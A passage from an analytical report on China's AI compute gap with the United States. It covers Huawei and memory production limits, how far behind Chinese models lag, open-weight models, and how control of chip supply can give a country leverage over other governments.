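Huawei cannot meet demand for its AI chips even within China and has shelved plans to sell them around the world, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Another country that lost access to American chips could not expect China to replace them soon.

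By a rough estimate, domestic chips and smuggling would slow the fall in China's share of the world's compute during 2026 but not stop it. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold that year, from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents, China's 2 million would fall from 10% of the total to 4% with no new chips. Chinese companies would add around 1.1 million, an estimate based on Huawei's share of about 80% of their output. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add about half a million. China would then end the year with 3.6 million, or 7% of the world's compute.

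By that estimate, smuggling and domestic production replace about half of the share that China would lose in a complete cutoff. The estimate excludes chips rented abroad. It is generous in counting chips that Huawei could make only with stockpiled foreign memory.

### Why memory is the first limit and chip performance the next

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and better was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. CXMT was using only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM, so China could make far more logic dies than it could supply with memory.

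Epoch AI separates Nvidia's lead into two parts by comparing how much usable HBM each company gets and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the gap in compute would be:

- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly and is projected to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028. The gap in compute per gigabyte grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. SMIC would struggle to close that gap without machines that use extreme ultraviolet light.

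With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This is a low estimate rather than a forecast, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's published plans do not rely on slower memory in later generations, but the company could change those plans.

Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers such a volume implausible.

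### The Horinger data center

Huawei's campus at Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's capacity from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, which indicates how much heat the buildings can shed and so how much power the servers inside can use. They assumed that each building contains the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened.

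By this estimate, Horinger's three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Together these chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in the United States, has about 14 times as much compute. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2.

By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs. Even if all these chips were in one data center, their combined rating of about 900,000 H100-equivalents would be lower than that of Colossus 2.

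Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after two more buildings open. The second is due to use Ascend 950 chips and would need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 in the buildings already running. China's electricity surplus makes this higher power use practical.

### The case that China will catch up

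Comparing individual chips may understate what Huawei can do, because customers use chips in large groups. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each having a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip. Those figures give the Huawei system about 1.8 times the total performance (384 ÷ 72 ÷ 3), so it can outperform Nvidia's for developers whose work suits such a system.

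Larger systems do not increase the number of chips, though. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill fewer than 4,000 systems of this size. Its next system is meant to connect 8,192 chips, but they could not all exchange data at full speed. Chips in the same rack would have fast links, while those at opposite ends of the system would share slower and possibly congested ones. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the system's performance.

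China also has more room to build. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of China's data centers at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. China therefore has more than two-fifths of the American data center capacity but only about a seventh of the AI compute. Much of the capacity serves ordinary computing, but the comparison suggests that buildings and power are not what limits China's AI compute. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, see China's growing electricity supply as a way to narrow the gap. Spare power would become a larger advantage if American companies ran short of it while Chinese chip output kept rising.

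Software may also improve as more developers use Ascend chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model called R2 on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Even so, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

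Serving a model to users is easier to move to new hardware than training one, because the work can be split among small groups of chips. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic AI chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Customers like Meituan find faults that Huawei can fix, as American developers have long done for Nvidia. Export controls add to this feedback by giving Chinese developers a reason to put up with difficult software.

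### Lithography and the years after 2030

The most important machine China lacks is an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines for advanced lithography until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can probably reach the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process at best. A commenter in an online discussion of the Huawei paper *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could have the technology soon after 2030. The commenter also thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute, especially if American companies run short of power.

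Huawei plans to stack one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding the two layers. Besi, a leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

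Stacking dies is easier for phone chips, where Huawei is trying it first. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of small phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks would work. For dies of 800 square millimeters, only 1% to 2% of stacks would work, even before counting bonding faults. Huawei plans to use its stacking technique, LogicFolding, in an Ascend AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack dies made with a much denser process. Huawei has since brought parts of its roadmap forward (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

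Memory may improve sooner than lithography. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese companies would start two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. China would still be far behind, since Nvidia is likely to produce several times that amount as early as 2028. But Huawei's output in that one year would be more than half of the world's total compute at the end of 2025.

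## Whether computing capacity decides AI capability

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of website coding, even though Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2026. Until that release, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

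Results like this make the fourth premise, that compute decides AI capability, the most disputed in the chain. The premise combines three separate claims. Compute may limit how good a model a country can train. It may limit how many people can use the model at once, and how many copies can work through long tasks as agents. It may also limit the pace of research, because developers test new ideas by training trial models. Nearly all published comparisons between countries look at each country's best model.

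### What more training compute does

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the right tokens more likely. A model with more parameters can capture finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Both require more arithmetic:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens requires about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers would complete them in about 25 days.

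As compute grows, prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the avoidable error. Progress gets expensive quickly because each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before.

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. A developer might improve the network's design, clean the training text, or choose a better ratio of parameters to tokens. Researchers measure such improvements as compute-equivalent gains. If a new method needs one-fifth of the compute to match the old one, the gain is fivefold. In principle, a country with a fifth of its rival's chips could match the rival's results with such a method, if the rival did not adopt it too.

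### Dividing the credit between compute and technique

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their statistical model divides each score, converted to log-odds, into four parts: compute, methods the whole field shared at the time, methods particular to the developer, and factors specific to the individual language model. With everything else equal, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%.

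The analysis of what drove progress at the frontier compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 |
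| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier come from training compute, and that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

Technique matters much more away from the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. A country can get older capabilities with less and less compute, but it needs more every year to have the best model.

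The compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published, is the least reliable number in the frontier comparison. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. This is probably too high, because 100,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform that many operations at the speed assumed above. If the true figure is a tenth as large, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still three times that of shared methods. The researchers also found compute to be the main factor when they repeated the analysis without any models from this source.

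A more serious limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and have led the field since late 2024. When the researchers added the ten they had data for, they found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

Earlier research estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they made training less than ten times more efficient.

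To find the rest, the researchers trained models at a range of sizes using two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is now the basis of nearly all language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers estimated that the switch to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between parameters and training text account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

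If this is right, better methods are a poor substitute for chips, because the most valuable ones give their full benefit only in very large training runs. A team limited to small experiments might not notice how valuable they are. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of Llama 2 70B, so applying the results to very large runs is a very long extrapolation. The two studies are also not fully independent, since they share an author and both come from MIT.

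### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's data to mid-August. The first American model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Because Kimi K3's score is uncertain, the true lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

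*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It counts an open-weight model's lag from the first day a proprietary model had an equal or better score to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next flagship, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4.

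In its own evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in tests of hacking ability, recent open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

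| Measured by | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, on 70 narrow hacking tests | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, when the parameters came out | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka, November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

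Part of the apparent narrowing in the table, from a gap of eight months to about two or three during 2026, comes from the choice of model. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was also more than eight months behind, which supports CAISI's figure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out the same week and was only five months behind, so judging China by DeepSeek alone that month would have overestimated the American lead.

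The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, and it is smallest on the day a follower releases its model. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell another 29 days behind between November 4 and December 3 because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

Different tests of the same model can also give different rankings. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model opened to paying users in October, it ranked second in the world on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On the Progress Index, it was only level with Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford's annual survey put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A percentage like this is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how long the follower would need to close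 the gap.

These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that American developers may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they kept private. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but a company with more compute can more easily keep one for its own research.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, therefore went too far when he argued in a report after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up (quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap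 with U.S*).

The same data also show that compute, though perhaps necessary for a leading model, is not enough to produce one. Meta is one of the largest owners of AI chips, and xAI built the giant Colossus 2 data center. In August 2026, their newest models scored 155.2 and 156.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3. Amazon's best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The uncertainty ranges for Meta, xAI and Moonshot overlap, and nobody outside Amazon knows how much compute went into Ergo. Still, companies with far more chips than Moonshot did not produce clearly better models.

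### The lag that a compute deficit predicts

A simple calculation shows how far behind China would be if compute were all that mattered. Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and the follower always has 1/k as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown k-fold, which takes L years, where gᴸ = k. Therefore:

L = log k ÷ log g

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. The size of China's compute deficit depends on the measure. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute on its territory as China, its largest data center has about 14 times the compute of Huawei's campus at Horinger, and its companies may own more than 20 times as much compute as Chinese companies. For a sevenfold deficit, the predicted lag is log 7 ÷ log 4.1, or 1.4 years.

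The predicted lag is too long because it leaves out improvements in methods. If both countries learn of new methods at the same time, the follower's effective compute grows through greater efficiency as well as more chips. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods of their study. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly factor, a, is about 3.5. The formula becomes L = log k ÷ log(g × a).

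| US compute as a multiple of China's | Lag from compute alone | Lag with shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 14 | 22 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 25 months | 13 months |

The growth rate may be out of date, because deliveries of new compute have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grows at that slower rate, the predicted lag for a sevenfold deficit is 25 months from compute alone, or 11 months with shared methods.

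The observed lag of two to eight months is shorter than every prediction in the table. But compute and methods both improve so fast that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, a follower with a sevenfold compute deficit would be only nine months behind. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that compute does not matter.

### Why the observed lag is shorter

Published research already accounts for much of the difference between the two columns of predictions. The calculation generously assumes that Chinese developers learn of every new method immediately. If American companies could keep their methods secret for six months, the predicted lag for a sevenfold computing deficit would rise from nine months to about 12. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest a longer lag, because a developer with less compute would gain less from the same discovery.

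Chinese developers may also put a larger share of their compute into their best model. Suppose an American company uses 20% of its compute to train its flagship model and a Chinese company uses 60%. A sevenfold deficit in chips then becomes only a 2.3-fold deficit in the training run, and the predicted lag with shared methods drops to about four months. These shares are invented, but a difference of that size would be enough to explain Kimi K3. The Chinese company would have less compute left for serving users and for research.

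If Chinese companies own a twentieth as much compute as American ones and rent enough to increase their total by 60%, their deficit falls from 20-fold to 12.5-fold, which shortens the predicted lag by only about two months. The effect could be much larger for a single company that rents most of its compute.

Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets worked examples of difficult tasks without paying for the research and training behind them. Mertens and colleagues include the use of "teacher models" among a developer's own methods, so some of what they count as technique may come from another company's compute.

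Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it requires continued access to the leader's models and does not work on models the leader keeps private. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent distillation, and their safeguards have already slowed Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason.

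Benchmarks may also make followers look better than they are. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, considers closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. AISI found a somewhat longer gap on hacking exercises that require many steps than on short, narrow tasks.

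If the same four-month difference applied to Kimi K3, its lag on Epoch AI's index would grow from about four months to eight, close to the nine months that a sevenfold deficit predicts. The match is only suggestive, because both numbers depend on rough assumptions, but it does show that no single explanation has to account for the whole difference. Distillation, concentrated training and benchmarks that overstate capability could each account for several months, and nobody has yet measured their effects separately.

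Lambert (2026), in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, is still surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead from late 2025 onward, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. He thinks they could widen their lead by training directly on feedback from live users, which would favor companies with enough compute to serve many people. He also sees the long-term contest as more about economics than ability, because developers need revenue to pay for further investment.

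### What Chinese developers report

Developers' accounts are the most direct evidence on whether compute limits the pace of research, though unnamed people relayed the recent ones. People familiar with the matter told reporters in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute.

How far Moonshot would fall behind depends on what it could do with the extra time. If each new model were still as close to the frontier on release day as before, the average lag would grow by three months, because Moonshot would take longer to replace each model. The lag would grow more if each release brought the same improvement as before but took twice as long. Moonshot's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by almost 17 points between July 2025 and July 2026, while the frontier has been rising by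 14 points a year. At half its former pace, Moonshot would gain about 8 points a year and fall nearly five months further behind every year.

Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026. The new American rule on remote access could delay that to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to the same reporting, because training a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters takes a great deal of compute. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, scarcity has pushed the company toward the kind of efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found below the frontier.

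The sources for these statements are anonymous, the Moonshot figure is a forecast, and a company that is late with a product has reason to blame someone else. Chip restrictions also tightened at about the same time as safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as suddenly under pressure from both. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

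Moonshot and Z.AI both apparently expect to slow down without foreign chips, though they are among the developers that critics cite as proof that chips don't matter. This fits the claim that compute determines the pace of research better than the claim that it determines who has the best model. A developer short of compute can still complete one very large training run, but it has less compute left for the trial runs that lead to the next model.

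### Open-weight models and countries with few chips

Open-weight models pose the most serious challenge to the idea that computing capacity decides AI capability. A country without a large data center can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was two months behind the frontier when its parameters were released. Its companies and government can adapt the model and run it on their own systems without paying for the original training, and no supplier country can take it back. By this argument, any country can have AI capability, even though compute decides which countries can create it.

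The argument works well for modest use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model when it came out. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough to hold the model with room left to run it. Renting the server would cost about $500,000 a year at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip-hour that The Business Times quotes. A ministry, university or large hospital could afford that.

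Serving a whole country takes many more chips. Running a model requires about two operations per token for each parameter in use, and large models usually use only some of their parameters at a time. The figures in the table are for a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, on H100s assumed to reach a quarter of their peak speed for 8-bit numbers. Each chip could process about 430 million tokens a day.

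| Use | Tokens a day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million people chatting, 10,000 tokens each | 100 billion | About 230 |
| 10 million workers using agents, 2 million tokens each | 20 trillion | About 47,000 |
| 20 million workers using agents, 2 million tokens each | 40 trillion | About 94,000 |

Running AI agents for 20 million workers would need more compute than Huawei's entire Horinger campus has. The estimate of how many chips this would take could be off by a factor of several. Peak-hour demand and slow output raise the number, while smaller models and reusing stored results for repeated requests lower it.

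The gap between the first two rows matters more than the exact figures. A country could offer basic chatbots to millions of people with a few hundred chips, or perhaps a few thousand to cover busy hours. Supplying agents to the same number of workers takes about 200 times as many chips. Those 47,000 H100s and the rest of the data center would draw about 80 megawatts. A country that could not import the chips would struggle to find substitutes. Open weights therefore weaken the premise much more for simple services than for the uses that may matter most to an economy.

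Countries with few chips have some ways around this. They can use smaller models for routine work, and Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. Efficiency gains will keep reducing the compute needed for any fixed level of ability. These countries can also pay a foreign company to run the model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But a country that does this loses the independence that made open weights attractive, because the company can close its account.

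Future open-weight models also depend on compute. A downloaded model keeps working, but its users fall further behind every month unless a developer with enough chips publishes a better one. Moonshot's models led the open-weight field in late 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American alternative, trailed them by about three months. If Moonshot's releases slowed for lack of foreign chips, every country that relies on its free models would wait longer for the next one.

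## When the power to withhold gives leverage

A country that lost access to AI chips would have slower AI research, fewer people using AI, or both. The fifth premise is that a supplier country can use the threat of this loss to change another government's behavior. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory behind such threats for older kinds of dependence, such as dependence on oil, bank payments and manufactured goods. We can use this theory to estimate roughly how much a supplier can demand with a given threat.

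### Unequal gains from trade

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbors before the Second World War. Both sides gained from the trade, but not equally. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbor, and these make up only 2% of the neighbor's imports. Stopping the trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only inconvenience the large one.

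*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces the problem to Adam Smith. Smith thought free trade would flow through so many small channels that no country would need to worry about losing one. Hirschman did not expect trade to be so spread out, and he devised an index to measure its concentration. The modern version is the sum of the squares of each partner's share of a country's trade. A country with ten equal partners scores 0.10, while one that does 90% of its trade with one partner and 10% with another scores 0.82. Economists now use the index mainly to measure competition between companies.

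In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman added an account of how networks give states leverage, which they called "weaponized interdependence." Much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off. The state does not have to be its target's main trading partner. For example, the United States has pressed SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, into joining American financial sanctions. TSMC is a similar hub for AI chips, and the United States has leverage over it because its factories use American equipment.

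Dependence on a single country does not always create a chokepoint. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three conditions for one. One country or a close coalition must dominate the market, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and a cutoff must hurt the target much more than the country that imposes it.

American tariffs fail the first condition because the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so exporters shut out of the American market can still sell elsewhere. China supplied roughly three-quarters of American mask imports when the pandemic began, but medical masks failed the second condition because American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Rare earths meet all three conditions. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, and Fishman cites an estimate that losing 30% of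 the American supply of neodymium alone would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

AI chips meet the first two conditions fairly well. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The third is harder to judge because it depends on who the buyer is and what they can withhold in return.

### The most a threat can buy

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a model with three stages. First, every government sets its own policies, such as subsidies for domestic suppliers. Then the supplier country threatens to cut off foreign companies unless they do something costly, which could be a payment, a change in whom they trade with, or a political concession. Finally, each company decides whether to comply, and production takes place. A company complies only if:

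value with the input − cost of the demand ≥ value without the input

The supplier can therefore demand at most the difference between the two values. A company that would earn $100 million a year with American chips and $70 million with the best alternative would accept demands that cost it up to $30 million a year and refuse anything more. If a better alternative raised the second figure to $90 million, the limit would drop to $10 million, even though the company would still prefer American chips.

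The same reasoning applies to a government, although it also has political preferences to weigh against the money.

### The formula

The value without the input depends on what other suppliers can offer. Let w be the share of a buyer's spending on foreign supplies of an input that goes to the country making the threat. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch between foreign sources. If one source becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers reduce their relative purchases from it by about s percent. When the supplier country withholds its share, the price index of the foreign input rises by this factor:

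(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

The formula follows from a standard model of demand. In this model, the price index raised to the power 1 − s is a sum with one term for each source, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that source's share of spending. Removing the supplier country, whose share is w, leaves 1 − w of the sum. Raising 1 − w to the power 1/(1 − s) then gives the factor.

| Share withheld (w) | Factor if s = 6 | Factor if s = 1.78 |
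|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 370 |

A factor of 19 means that buyers would have to spend 19 times as much on the remaining sources to get the same usefulness, not that a chip would sell for 19 times as much.

Clayton and colleagues use s = 6 for goods and non-financial services, and s = 1.78 for financial services. Neither value is an estimate for AI chips, and economists find s hard to estimate even for ordinary goods. For AI chips, s is probably higher for companies that only run finished models than for developers that train them.

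The model describes the medium run, when companies have had time to rearrange their purchases but their country has not had time to build a new industry. Losses could be larger in the first months after a cutoff and smaller after ten years.

If one country supplies all of a buyer's foreign chips, the factor is infinite, and the buyer's own production limits its losses. In their main estimates, Clayton and colleagues assume that home and foreign products replace each other half as easily as foreign products do, which gives an elasticity of 3 when s = 6. If a country makes half its chips by value and loses all the foreign ones, its price index for chips as a whole would rise by a factor of (1/0.5)^(1/2), or 1.4. If it made only a tenth, the factor would be 3.2. China can fall back on domestic AI chips, but most other buyer countries have none.

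The loss to the whole economy also depends on how much the country spends on the input. Suppose 1% of a country's spending on inputs goes to foreign AI chips, and a supplier with 90% of that market withholds them. A simplified version of the model gives a loss of about 0.4% of national income if s = 6, and 2.2% if s = 1.78. These figures leave out knock-on effects. If banks, hospitals and factories all came to rely on AI, losing the chips would reduce national income by far more than the country's spending on them suggests.

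Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power over other countries relies heavily on finance and that Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. These estimates are weak evidence about chips because the main one uses 2019 data and groups all goods and non-financial services together.

### Why a small rival matters

The threatened loss grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − w), so it rises steeply as the supplier approaches a monopoly. The first competitor to appear therefore reduces the supplier's leverage the most. If the supplier's share falls from 99% to 90%, the loss halves, whatever the value of s. A further fall from 90% to 80% reduces the remaining loss by only 30%.

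Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) make this point in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for general readers, by comparing control of 95% of an input with control of 85%. They argue that a buyer has almost no alternatives at 95% but meaningful ones at 85%. By their formula, though, the loss falls by only 37% from 95% to 85%. With s at 1.78, the factor at 85% is still about 11, which few buyers would find tolerable.

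Huawei is the only sizable alternative supplier of AI chips outside the American coalition. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that Huawei will produce a little under 4% of the combined output of Huawei and Nvidia. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, compares production of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, which would put Huawei's share at 1% to 2%. With s = 6, these shares give factors between 1.9 and 2.5. The range is wide because the factor is very sensitive to small errors in the coalition's share when that share is near 100%.

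Market share can also overstate how much a rival supplier helps the buyer. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can fill the buyer's orders at unchanged prices. Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so American leverage over other countries is stronger than Huawei's market share suggests. That leverage could weaken quickly if Huawei began to export even a modest number of chips.

### Why coalitions matter

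High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows the advantage of countries acting together. With an illustrative value of s = 6, an American cutoff of Micron's 15% of the market would raise the price index by 3%, and a Korean cutoff of the other 85% would raise it by 46%. If both countries withheld their memory, the buyer would have almost nothing except what Chinese companies can make.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to coordinate export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Even with these lists, enforcement often required pressure on foreign companies or governments. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws on CoCom to explain why controls aimed at China are difficult to design. It notes that the Biden administration negotiated its technology controls with countries that are central to the semiconductor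 sector and are also some of America's closest allies.

A supplier country that wants to enlist a foreign company such as ASML can pressure the company or its government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, find advantages to both. One advantage of pressuring companies is that each considers only its own costs. If many companies drop a rival's technology under pressure, it becomes less useful to the companies still using it, which makes them easier to pressure too. A government would take this effect into account and resist more.

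A country that controls chip supply can get concessions from another government that it could not get from any single company. Suppose a country's carmakers depend on American chips, while its telephone companies use Chinese equipment and have little need for anything American. Threatening the telephone companies would achieve nothing, but threatening to cut off the carmakers' chips might persuade the government to order the Chinese equipment removed.

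### When two suppliers compete

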